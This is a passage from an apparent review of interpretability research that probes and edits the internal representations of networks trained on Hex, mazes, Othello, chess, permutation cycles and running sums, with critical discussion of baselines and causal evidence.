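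Long-term concepts were easiest to read in the middle layers and short-term ones in the final layers. Networks with two and four layers showed the same pattern. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term concepts may need more layers because they depend on more of the board, or may appear late because they directly affect the choice of move.

The short-term labels may also correlate too closely with the network's own output. When a bridge completes a chain between two edges, its owner is certain to win with correct play, and scattering the bridge's stones usually breaks the chain. A probe could then succeed by reading the predicted winner, much as a probe for holes can succeed by reading the digit. The long-term boards mostly avoid this problem, so their slightly lower scores are better evidence that the network represents a concept it was never trained to output.

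Even these boards don't establish that the probed concept is the bridge. The two stones of a bridge are always two steps apart. Any given cell has at most 18 of the other 80 cells within two steps, so the stones of a scattered pair are usually farther apart. Suppose half of the boards have a bridge and the owner has no other stones. A probe that detected only whether the stones were close together would be right on all the bridges and at least 62/80 of the other boards, or about 89% overall. Its selectivity would also be high, because scrambling destroys closeness along with adjacency. A stricter test would use near misses, such as two stones in a straight line with one empty cell between them, which are easy to generate from the rule for a bridge.

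### Playing the concept

Lovering and colleagues also built behavioural tests, with 100 boards per concept, because a probe cannot show whether the program plays well when a concept matters. For the seven concepts that help a player connect, they placed the pattern on the board and linked it to the edges. They also gave the opponent a chain that would win if the program replied wrongly. In the bridge test, White plays in one of the two shared cells, and Black must take the other or lose.

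The positions had to be this forced because the program's training rewards a slow win as much as a quick one. Lovering and colleagues describe a position in which the program already had three bridges that guaranteed a win, and most moves had an estimated value above 0.98 on a scale from −1 to 1. In 49 of 100 continuations, it took more moves than necessary. A test that counted every slow win as a failure would underestimate what the program could do.

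By the end of training, the program could use all seven of these concepts to win. Its results began to improve about halfway through training, and the moves chosen by the search improved before those chosen by the network alone. Probe accuracy began to improve even later. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers the concepts first and the network then learns them by imitating the search.

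This order is plausible, since search can find the right reply in a forced position without representing a bridge, by trying moves and seeing which one wins. But the comparison of dates is rough, because Lovering and colleagues define the first improvement as a 5% rise over the baseline, and a pass rate and a probe accuracy may not be equally sensitive to the same change in the network. The moves the network chooses without search are better evidence of what it has learned than the moves chosen with search.

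The tests for dead and captured cells required the program to avoid those cells for the rest of a game against itself. Even at the end of training, it made useless moves in about 25% of these tests. Probes for these two concepts also had lower scores than most of the others. Both results may be because a wasted move doesn't change the result of a game that is already decided, so training does little to teach the network to recognise one. The failures suggest that the network doesn't reliably avoid dead cells, but they are only weak evidence that it cannot identify them.

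### How the network learned the board

Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the network's weights reflect which cells on the board are neighbours. The first layer multiplies the list of cells by a weight matrix, so each cell has its own vector of weights, called its embedding. They took the dot product of every pair of embeddings and checked whether the highest values belonged to neighbouring cells. They fitted no classifier, so this result cannot be due to a probe learning the board.

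By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, the cells' nearest neighbours in the embeddings almost matched those on the real board. They later matched fully, then drifted slightly, and at the end of training some cells along the top and bottom edges had their closest match two cells away. A ranking score for the whole board began to rise about halfway through training, after the first improvements in the behavioural tests, so the network evidently didn't learn a map of the board before it learned the concepts.

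The main limitation, which Lovering and colleagues acknowledge, is that they did not test whether the representations cause the moves. For example, they did not show that the program misplays a bridge on the boards where the probe fails to detect it. They also note that every behavioural test could be described as interrupting an opponent who is about to win. A program with only that general skill might pass many of these tests, though the results did differ somewhat between concepts.

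Later work on a larger board has the same limitation. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) shows attention maps, which indicate the parts of the input that a layer combines, from a network for 19×19 Hex. One map highlights only the black stones needed for a winning chain. Another highlights virtual connections, the class of unbreakable links that includes bridges. These are individual examples, and a proper test could use a rule to label the stones in thousands of positions.

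### Reading a maze from one token

Mazes allow a more direct test, because changing one connection can change the correct path. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on mazes written as text. Each cell of the grid has its own token, such as (2,3). The text lists all pairs of connected cells in random order, then the start, the target, and a marker for the beginning of the path. The model then writes the path one cell at a time.

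Ivanitskiy and colleagues probed the activation at that last marker. They fitted a separate linear probe for each combination of layer, cell and one of the four directions. Each probe predicts a wall if its dot product with the activation is above 0.5. The marker is the same in every maze, so its activation contains no information about the walls until attention brings some in from earlier tokens. If the probes succeed, the network must have gathered the map into a single vector.

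In their best model, jirpy, the probes could reconstruct most of a maze. Accuracy was highest at the second of twelve layers and then declined, as one would expect for an intermediate concept that training doesn't keep readable up to the output. In a sweep over other models, four fifths of those that solved mazes well and had a probe accuracy above 90% had their best probes at layer 2, and the rest at layer 3. In models that performed poorly, the maze often became readable only in later layers, and accuracy never exceeded 80%.

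These averages are higher than they would be for the inner walls alone, because the outer walls are always present. A 6×6 maze has 144 combinations of cell and direction, of which 24 are outer walls. If the maze has no loops and every cell can be reached, 35 of the 60 possible inner connections are open. Predicting that every outer wall is present and every inner connection is open would be right (24 + 70)/144 = 65% of the time. If every outer wall is predicted correctly, an overall accuracy of 90% corresponds to 88% on the inner connections, and 80% to 76%. The result is still clearly above guessing, but accuracy on the inner connections would be a better measure.

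In a maze without loops, some path connects every pair of cells, so there are no unconnected cells for a probe to detect. The probes test only whether two adjacent cells have a wall between them, which the input text states directly. Success therefore shows that the network has collected and arranged the listed connections, but not that it has worked out any connection longer than one step.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues tracked jirpy through training and found that probe accuracy improved most when the model's performance did. A related paper, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, reports that the representations formed during a sharp rise in generalisation. The timing suggests that the map is useful, but some other change in the network could have produced both the map and the better performance.

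Other results make it doubtful that every solver needs such a map. Some models in the sweep solved mazes well even though the probes could not decode the maze. A smaller model, trained only on mazes without forks, had no clear linear map either. Jirpy sometimes went through walls. On 6×6 mazes, it reached the target 99% of the time, and 84% of its paths were valid. On 7×7 mazes, which were denser than any in its training data, it reached the target 98% of the time, but only 30% of its paths avoided walls.

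The model doesn't need the map to predict the cell after the marker, because that cell is always the start of the path, which the model can copy from earlier in the text. To predict later steps, it could use the map at the marker or the original list. Only an intervention can show which source it uses.

### Adding and removing connections

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) carried out such interventions on two new models in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. Stan learns a separate vector for each position in the text and solved 96.6% of its mazes. Terry uses rotary position encoding, which represents the distances between tokens, and solved 94.3%.

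In both models' input, a semicolon follows each pair of connected cells, and the first layer gathers information about the pair there. All four of Terry's attention heads in that layer (the parts that copy information between tokens) and three of Stan's eight attend from the semicolon to the tokens one and three places earlier, which are the two cells. One of Stan's heads attends more to cells whose row and column numbers add up to an even number, and another attends more to cells with an odd sum. Two adjacent cells always have one even sum and one odd sum, so these two heads together can copy both ends of any connection.

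To find the resulting features, Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, a common form of the sparse dictionary learning mentioned earlier. A sparse autoencoder converts each activation *h* into a longer list of features *f*, most of them zero, and reconstructs *h* from them:

f = max(0, Wh + b), h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ + c.

Each *dᵢ* is a direction in activation space. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the features, so only a few are active at a time. Each activation had 512 numbers and the autoencoder had 2,048 features, of which an average of 21 were active in Terry and 28 in Stan. Replacing the original activations with the reconstructions left the models' behaviour unchanged.

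The autoencoder does not identify which feature stands for which connection, so the researchers used the known structure of the maze as labels. For each possible connection, they trained a decision tree on 10,000 balanced examples to predict from the features at the semicolon whether that connection had just been listed. A single feature was nearly always enough in Terry, but in Stan the tree needed two, one specific to the connection and one shared by all connections.

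Spies and colleagues think this explains why earlier attempts to edit such models along probe directions failed. A probe fitted to Stan's activations would combine the specific feature with the shared one, because both help to predict the label. Moving the activation along the probe's direction would also disturb the shared feature, so even a very accurate probe could give a poor direction for an edit.

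To intervene on a feature, they switched it on by setting it to the highest value seen in a small sample, or off by setting it to zero. They did this at every semicolon, since a connection that isn't in the list has no semicolon of its own. An edit counted as successful if the model then gave the correct path for the edited maze. In one example, switching on Terry's feature for the connection between (1,2) and (1,3) made the model take a route through a wall that was still in its input. A random disturbance would rarely produce exactly the right new path, so these successes are strong evidence that the model uses the feature.

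Adding connections generally worked better than removing them. In Stan, additions succeeded in 35% of cases and all removals failed. The failed removals are weak evidence about the features, because Stan could not solve the test mazes even before the edit. Removing a connection from a maze without loops can leave no route to the target, so these tests began with a maze that had one extra connection, which made the text longer than any in Stan's training data. The successful additions are more surprising, because they gave Stan a maze that it could not have handled as text. Its learned position vectors limited the length of its input, but its later layers could apparently use more connections than that input could hold.

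Terry could handle longer inputs, yet removals were still less effective than additions. Spies and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Another possible explanation is that the two cells are still next to each other in the text after the feature at the semicolon has been switched off, so later layers could read the connection from there. Adding a connection may only require supplying it in one place. The strength of the edit also mattered, since additions at a fixed strength were mostly less effective than additions based on observed values.

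### A misleading score for a connected path

Researchers have also probed for connections between distant points. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a network that solves 30×30 mazes by repeatedly updating a high-level and a low-level internal state. It draws a complete path on the grid after each of 16 steps. One concept they probed for was whether the path connects the start to the goal, which is determined from the network's drawing rather than from the maze.

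Linear probes on the high-level state predicted this label with 78.6% accuracy after the first step and 94.5% after the last. But the label also became less balanced. By the last step, the network drew a valid path in 92.4% of the 1,000 test mazes, and every valid path connects the start to the goal. A probe that always predicted "connected" would therefore score at least 92.4%. The high-level probe was at most about two points better, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.6 points across five splits of the data. The probe on the low-level state scored 92.3%, no better than always predicting "connected".

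The related probe for a valid path shows the effect more clearly. Its accuracy rose from 84.6% to 95.7%, but its advantage over a constant answer fell from about nine points to about three. Only about 25% of paths were valid after the first step, so always answering "invalid" would have scored about 75% at that point.

Rodrigues and Kang then removed the probes' directions from the activations. This had only a small effect on the network, no greater than removing random directions. Replacing the whole low-level state with one from another maze had a far larger effect, reducing the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fifth step onward. The state therefore matters to the network, but the probes did not isolate the part that matters. This is not very surprising for the connection probe, which improved little on a constant answer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) cautions more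 generally, based on other tasks, that removing one probe direction does not necessarily erase the concept, because other directions may still encode it.

### Language models and the format of a maze

The networks above were trained on mazes or Hex alone. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave mazes to four general-purpose language models and measured only their answers. Each maze was either a list of connected cells or a grid of characters showing walls and open paths. There were 50 mazes of each size. When told to reason step by step, the models found the correct path in the following percentages of mazes.

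| Model | 5×5, list | 5×5, grid | 7×7, list | 7×7, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86 | 34 | 80 | 16 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 78 | 26 | 60 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74 | 30 | 40 | 14 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 32 | 24 | 16 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on methods tied to a particular format and lack a robust internal map. A model that converted both formats into the same map should do about equally well on both. But the prompt mattered as much as the format. Without the instruction to reason step by step, Gemini did worse on lists than on grids, solving 8% of the 5×5 mazes given as lists and 34% of those given as grids. With the instruction, it solved 86% of the lists and still 34% of the grids. A list of connections is easy to search in writing, one cell after another, so the gap may partly reflect how well each format suits written search.

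In another test, the models answered four questions about distances in one maze, and the last question repeated the first. Gemini and GPT-5-mini mostly worked out the answer again in nearly the same words. Claude sometimes referred to its earlier analysis, and DeepSeek gave a much shorter answer the second time. Li and colleagues see the repeated work as a failure to build up knowledge of the maze. But the repetition is weak evidence about the activations, because a model with a perfect internal map could also write out the same steps twice.

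They acknowledge that the models may encode spatial structure without using it consistently, and recommend probes as a next step. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (2026) reports such probes on a model that handles text and images. Nonlinear probes predicted the coordinates of points along a path through 5×5 mazes when the text hid those coordinates. The probes did no better than guessing on a randomly initialised copy of the model, so they were not simply computing the positions themselves. However, a position on a path is a different concept from the connections around it.

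The two formats used by Li and colleagues would make a good out-of-family test for those connections. Researchers could fit a probe for each wall to a language model's activations on mazes presented as lists, then test the probes on the same mazes presented as grids, using the same rule to label both. If the probes transferred, the model would have a shared map that it uses poorly on grids. If they did not, fitting new probes to the grids would show whether the walls could still be decoded in a different form.

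## Probing for board states and the steps of an algorithm

The Hex network received the whole board as its input, and the maze solvers received a list of every connection. A list of the moves in a game describes the board only indirectly, because one has to replay the game to find where the discs are, and the effect of each move depends on the moves before it. A short program can do this without error, so the board after each move is a rule-defined concept that changes along the sequence. The value that a calculation has reached after each step is another such concept.

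### Othello from a list of moves

Othello starts with four discs in the centre of a 64-square board. A player places a disc on an empty square so that it traps one or more opposing discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs change colour. Each square fills only once, but the disc on it may change colour many times.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes OthelloGPT, a transformer trained to continue lists of Othello moves. Each of the 60 squares open to play had its own token, and nothing in the training data described the board, the colours or the rules. One version learned from 20 million random legal games and another from about 140,000 tournament games. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the first version and 5.17% for the second, compared with 93.29% for an untrained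 copy. To test for memorisation, the researchers removed all games that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, about a quarter of the total. A model trained on the rest still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty from the activation at the latest move. The lowest error over the eight layers, in percent, was:

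| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on tournament games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

On average over a game, about 47% of squares are empty, so always answering "empty" would be wrong 53% of the time. Probes on the untrained network had about half that error rate, probably because they could tell which squares were occupied. A square is occupied exactly when its token appears in the list of moves or it is one of the central four, and a probe can easily read this from any network that passes its input along. A probe that detected every occupied square and guessed the colours would be wrong on half of 53%, or 26.5%, which is almost exactly the error rate on the untrained network. The real test is therefore whether a probe can recover the colours. If all errors are about colour, the linear probe on the model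 trained on random games got the colour of 38% of the discs wrong, and the nonlinear probe 3%.

The nonlinear probe could not have replayed the games itself, because then it would also have succeeded on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed only the labels. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. On the model trained on random games, linear probes for these labels were 90.9% accurate at the first of eight depths and 99.6% accurate at the seventh. Linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75.0%, close to the 73.5% expected from detecting occupied squares and guessing the colours.

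The two labellings contain the same information once one knows whose turn it is, but a linear probe cannot convert one into the other. Let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. The two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to (0, 0), and so do the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). As with the rings and half rings, any linear probe gives both pairs the same total score, so it cannot score both black cases above both white ones. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which explains why the nonlinear probes had worked.

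In hindsight, the relative labels are the natural choice for Othello because the rule for trapping discs is the same for both players, so a network that represents "mine" and "yours" can use one procedure on every turn. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves and switch between odd and even positions from turn to turn, as a network would need to do to track ownership relative to the current player.

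Their baseline for an untrained network, at most 37% accuracy, is suspiciously low, since always answering "empty" would score about 47%. The 73% accuracy that Li and colleagues measured is a safer comparison, and the relative probes are still far more accurate than that. Accuracy per square also makes the probes look better at recovering the whole board than they are. If errors on different squares were independent, 99.6% accuracy per square would give a fully correct board only 77% of the time (0.996⁶⁴).

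A linear representation makes it easier to trace where each part comes from. Probes could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention layer and 98.9% just after it, as expected if attention copies the list of played squares forward. Linear probes could also detect which discs the latest move had flipped. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 75% to 97% over the layers.

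### Editing the board

Both teams then changed the represented board and checked whether the predicted moves changed with it. Li and colleagues took a partial game with board *B* and chose a board *B′* that differed in one square. They adjusted the activation *x* at the latest move by gradient descent,

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where *p* is the nonlinear probe, *L* is its cross-entropy for the new board and α sets the size of each step. They kept the model's weights fixed. An edit to a single layer would probably fail, because later layers gather information again from earlier moves, which still imply the old board. They therefore repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onward.

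If *B′* has *N* legal moves, a perfect edit makes these the model's top *N* predictions. The score counts the illegal moves among the top *N* predictions plus the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 edits, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without editing the activations. In another 1,000 cases, *B′* was a board that no legal game can reach, so the model could not have memorised its legal moves. The edits worked even better there, averaging 0.06 errors compared with 2.59 without them.

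Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with a single addition at each layer. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", for example, they added the probe's direction for "mine" at that square, multiplied by a constant. This gave 0.10 errors per edit. They could also erase a disc by adding the direction for "empty", which reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. Subtracting the direction for "turned over" was less effective, reducing the errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

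As with the edited mazes, changes this specific are strong evidence that the model uses the representation to choose its moves.

Li and colleagues also used the edits to map which squares matter for a prediction. They changed one square at a time and measured the effect on the probability of the top move. In the model trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always those that made the move legal. In the model trained on tournament games, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense because a strong player's choice of move depends on much more than legality.

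### A collection of local rules

The edits show that the model's encoded board state affects its predicted moves, but they don't show how the model computes that state. The model can't replay the game move by move, as the labelling program does, because a game has up to 60 moves that depend on one another and the model has only eight layers.

Nanda and colleagues found early signs that the model does not always derive its moves from its representation of the board. If it did, the board should become correct at an earlier layer than the moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves often became correct first, and more so towards the end. This also happened when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that made the moves legal. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simple rule such as "empty and surrounded by discs" might be enough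 to predict them. Yet editing the board representation still worked after move 30, with 0.11 errors against 1.99, so the model seems to combine such rules with the board representation.

Researchers who reverse-engineered OthelloGPT in 2024 found more direct evidence of local rules. One neuron in the second layer responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Because it depends on whether B4 and C4 are occupied but not on whose discs are there, it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. The probes' reading of a square often swings back and forth over the first few layers, as one would expect if it combined the outputs of many unreliable rules.

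The moves also seem to come from local rules. For about three quarters of the 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a particular move legal, the researchers found a neuron, among three of the later layers, that almost perfectly detected a small group of patterns including that one. Any one neuron had a small effect. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5 percentage points on average. Switching them off in the last layer raised it by 15 points, so the neurons there apparently suppress the move.

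The researchers could not rule out that the model also contains a short general algorithm. It is also unclear whether a network with eight layers could do much better, since even a general rule would have to check every square and direction separately. The evidence for local rules is compatible with the results from probes and edits, because the network can assemble an accurate board from many crude rules and then use that board to choose a move.

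### Same state, same continuations

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that a model can almost always predict legal moves without keeping track of the state. Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which players keep dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, even after someone gets four in a row. A model that picks columns at random represents nothing about the board, but its moves are all legal until a column fills up, so with 1,000 rows it chooses a legal move in more than 99% of states.

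A better test must compare longer continuations. Two boards may allow the same next move, and even the same sequences of twenty moves, but if they are different states, some sequence is legal from one and illegal from the other. This follows from the Myhill–Nerode theorem on finite automata, which are systems with a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Vafa and colleagues derive two tests from it. In the compression test, two sequences lead to the same state, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the sequences lead to different states, so the model should accept continuations that are legal only from the first state when they follow the first sequence and reject them when they follow the second. The model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 0.01.

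They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using shortest routes, shortest routes on a map with randomly altered distances, or random walks. In all three cases, nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal. The other scores, where 1 is perfect, were:

| Training routes | Linear probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
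| Shortest | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The last row shows the risk of relying on probes alone. A linear probe located the taxi 99% of the time, yet in half of the comparisons the model accepted different continuations after two routes that reached the same place and had the same final destination. The test is strict because a pair scores zero if the model accepts any continuation after one route but not the other. A slight difference in probability near the threshold could cause this.

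A test with detours suggests that the other two models' low scores have practical consequences. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the turns with random legal ones, the model trained on shortest routes completed only 8% of its journeys without an illegal turn. The model trained on random walks completed all of its journeys, and 74% when they replaced three quarters of the turns. So its compression score of 0.50 apparently mattered little when the number of detours was moderate.

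Vafa and colleagues also tested the two versions of OthelloGPT. The version trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction, and played almost perfect games after forced detours. The version trained on tournament games failed both tests and broke down immediately after a detour. This supports the conclusion that the first version, in which Nanda and colleagues found the linear representation, tracks the board. Vafa and colleagues' claim that existing measures don't separate the two versions seems too strong, because the second version made illegal moves 500 times as often and its best nonlinear probe had more than five times the error.

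### What the model builds on when it learns something new

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ask whether a model uses the board when it learns a new task. They argue that an ordinary probe can't show this, because it may be able to predict many different descriptions of the state from the activations, whichever one the model uses. They therefore train the model further on a small set of games in which each position is labelled 0 or 1. They assign the labels at random to each distinct board, so a position's label depends only on its board. They repeat this with many random assignments and examine the model's predictions on other games.

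The first score is high if the model tends to give the same label to two games that have reached the same board, and the second is high if it tends to give different labels to different boards. A transformer trained on Othello moves scored 0.70 on the first and 0.62 on the second, where 1 is perfect. One without that earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning Othello had therefore not made the transformer more likely to generalise by board. Four other kinds of network did better on the first score after learning Othello, but all four did worse on the second.

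This does not contradict the linear probe results. To do well on the first score, a model must ignore the order of the moves that led to the board. A network could represent the board perfectly but also keep a lot of information about the order of moves, and then base the new label on both. A linear probe would ignore the extra information. The comparison with OthelloGPT is also imperfect, because these were newly trained models whose top predictions were legal about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for OthelloGPT.

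Vafa and colleagues also investigated what the models use to generalise, if not the board, and found that the models tend to treat two different boards alike when both allow the same next moves. When they trained a model to output the full board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. They conclude that the models recover "enough of" the board to determine the legal moves. This fits the original training, which never penalises an error about a disc that has no effect on the next move. Such a disc may matter several moves later, but the model can compute its colour then.

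The random labels are an unusual task, since hardly any property one would want to know about a board changes completely when a single disc changes. Vafa and colleagues therefore tried three more natural functions, such as which colour has more discs. Models with better scores on the random labels also tended to learn these functions better, so the test seems to measure something useful despite its artificial labels.

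### Agreement between seven models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, defend the claim that language models learn the Othello board. They trained seven models of different designs and sizes, including GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA-2, on the same two collections of games. After training on all the random games, each model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was about 3% to 6%. Pretraining on ordinary text mostly made the models slower to learn the game.

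Their main evidence is that the models' activations resemble one another. They took the final activations *F₁* and *F₂* of two models on the same positions and found the linear map *W* that brings *WF₁* closest to *F₂*. They then measured the cosine similarity between *WF₁* and *F₂* on new games. In another version, they learned the map without pairing activations from the same position. Similarities ranged from 69% to 97% across the pairs of models they tabulated, although they give a figure of up to 99% in their summary.

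This is weaker evidence about the board than Yuan and Søgaard suggest. No step of the comparison uses the board, so two models could match because both represent the list of moves or the set of legal next moves. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games. The highest similarity, 97.2%, was between Bart and Mistral on random games, where their next moves were illegal 32% and 34% of the time. If models that often break the rules can be this similar, the similarity can't depend on an accurate board. Comparing untrained models would help show how much of the similarity comes from the shared input. Yuan and Søgaard also show examples in which the square most similar to the predicted one, judging by the models' vectors, is next to it on the board. This is more relevant evidence that the models learn the board's layout, but not that they track which discs are on it.

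Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "world model". Li and colleagues use it to mean an understandable model of the process that produces the data. Yuan and Søgaard describe it as a mapping that ideally preserves the structure of the world. Under the definition Vafa and colleagues gave in 2024, a model recovers the world only if it accepts exactly the legal sequences, so accepting one illegal move is enough to fail. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses a weaker condition, soundness, which requires only that the move a model chooses is always legal. OthelloGPT fails even this, though only about once in 10,000 moves. It is more useful to ask separately whether a model represents the board, uses it, computes it by a general method, and builds on it when learning something new. For the version of OthelloGPT trained on random games, there is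 good evidence that it represents the board and uses it. The evidence so far counts against a general method, and results on related models count against the model building on the board when learning something new.

### Concepts from a chess engine

Many interesting chess concepts are harder to define than the colour of a disc. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) took many of their labels from the chess engine Stockfish, whose evaluation function at the time added up hand-written scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats and other features of a position. They wrote short programs for further concepts, such as whether a player threatens checkmate. They then fitted sparse linear probes, which use as few of the activations as possible, to AlphaZero's network at many depths and many points in its training.

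Although AlphaZero learned without human games, many of these concepts became easier to predict as training went on. The probes showed when this happened and at which depth in the network. Unlike OthelloGPT, AlphaZero receives the current position directly, so these probes test what the network computes about the board rather than whether it can reconstruct it.

McGrath and colleagues cautioned that their probes might detect only correlates of a concept, or information that the network doesn't use. In their results, some of the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's overall score came from positions where a player could immediately capture a queen. Stockfish's static score doesn't account for the coming capture, but AlphaZero's evaluation does. Anyone who runs the same engine will get the same labels, but a number for king safety is one programmer's formula for a vague idea, so a low probe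 score may mean only that the network evaluates the king's position differently.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues later looked beyond features of the current position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, they found that the network of Leela Chess Zero, another strong engine, represents the best moves for later turns, and that these representations are crucial to its output in some positions.

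### Following a permutation one hop at a time

In all these games, the rule gives the right board at each move but not the steps the network should take to find it. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where the intermediate steps are also known. The input lists the edges of a directed cycle of 16 nodes in random order, followed by a starting node and a number of hops. If the edges lead from 3 to 11, from 11 to 6, from 6 to 2 and from 2 to 9, then four hops from 3 lead to 9 through the intermediate nodes 11, 6 and 2. The training data never include the intermediate nodes as steps towards an answer.

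They compared looped transformers with ordinary transformers of the same total depth. Their main looped model applied a block of four layers eight times. It learned the task in all five training runs, while an ordinary 32-layer model with eight times as many weights never did under the same settings. With a lower learning rate, the ordinary model learned the task in four of five runs.

The researchers fitted a linear probe for every intermediate node after every layer, using the activation just before the answer. They put all questions about the same cycle in the same set, either fitting or test. They measured selectivity against a control probe fitted to shuffled labels, and counted a node as decodable once selectivity reached 0.5. On an untrained looped model, the probes were within 0.8 percentage points of chance, so random layers do almost nothing to make the nodes decodable, unlike the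 random filters that make holes easy to count.

The first layer at which each node was decodable in a four-hop question, in one successful run of each kind, was:

| Model | First hop | Second hop | Third hop | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, 4 layers × 8 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| Ordinary, lower learning rate | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Ordinary, with extra training signals at layers 8, 16 and 24 | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

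Probes find the nodes steadily over the course of the looped model's computation, but in the ordinary model they find none until the last few layers, where all the nodes appear in quick succession. Both models give correct answers, so their outputs don't show this difference.

The pace also depends on how many times the block repeats. On eight-hop questions, the model with eight repetitions took roughly one hop per repetition. A model with a two-layer block and 16 repetitions finished by the twelfth, and one with an eight-layer block and four repetitions took several hops per repetition. There were exceptions, including one run of the model with 16 repetitions in which hops 2 to 7 never became decodable, although the model answered 99% of the questions correctly.

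Probes can also help determine which of two algorithms a model uses. In a cycle of 16 nodes, 12 hops forward lead to the same node as four hops backward. In the model with 16 repetitions, the peak selectivity was between 0.92 and 0.96 for every node on the forward route but at most 0.29 for the three intermediate nodes on the backward route, so the model evidently followed the forward route, even though it is longer.

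To check that the model uses these activations, Sesodia and colleagues replaced its activations on one question with those from another, a method called activation patching. The two questions had the same cycle and number of hops but different starting nodes. After a chosen repetition, the researchers patched the activations just before the answer and at its first digit, then let the loop continue. In two of the three runs they plotted, patching after the second repetition or later always produced the other question's answer. In the third, this happened only from the sixth repetition onward.

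This shows that the patched activations determine the answer, but it doesn't isolate the current node. The same result would follow if the activations held the starting node, or the final answer computed in advance. In a more specific test, the other question had the same starting node but a different cycle. If the activations pass on only the current node, the model should take the remaining hops from that node along the cycle in its own question. It did so more often than chance in only one of five runs, at a rate of 19% compared with 6% for guessing. The intermediate nodes are clearly present in most runs, but there is little evidence that the model uses each one by itself to find the next.

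### Running sums

In *States Hidden in Hidden States*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried the same approach on language models that nobody had trained for the task. They asked the models to add a list of numbers without writing intermediate results, then tested whether they could read the running sum from the activation at each plus sign. In the simplest version, a probe with one hidden layer chose among ten possible sums, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

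In the later layers of the 80-layer model Qwen-72B, the probe's best accuracy fell from 100% at the second plus sign to 99%, 74% and 62% at the next three, and 37% at the equals sign. This fits the models' lower accuracy on longer sums. In the first ten layers, the probe's best accuracy fell only from 92% to 75%.

The high scores in the early layers may have little to do with solving the problem. Prompting the model to ignore the formula and answer "apple" left these scores unchanged but sharply lowered those in the later layers. A layer that only gathers the numbers together could make their sum easy to predict, particularly for a probe with a hidden layer. Probing an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the score comes from this. A linear probe also worked in much of the network, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero between layers 50 and 65, while the larger probe's accuracy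 rose.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information at a plus sign by blocking tokens after the first plus sign from attending to the first number, while still letting them attend to the plus sign. The model kept some of its accuracy, though much less than without the block. But there is nothing to add yet at the first plus sign, so the test shows only that later tokens can get the first number through the plus sign. Placing the block after the third or fourth number would better test whether the model uses a running sum.

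Another result from Chen and colleagues doesn't fit a left-to-right sum very well. For *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, the probe's accuracy for *b* + *c* + *d* peaked in an earlier layer than its accuracy for the total. They take this as evidence that the model adds one number at a time. But a running sum that starts with *a* never produces *b* + *c* + *d*, so if the model adds the numbers one at a time, it may not add them in the order that the probes at the plus signs were designed to find.

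## What a failed probe does and does not show

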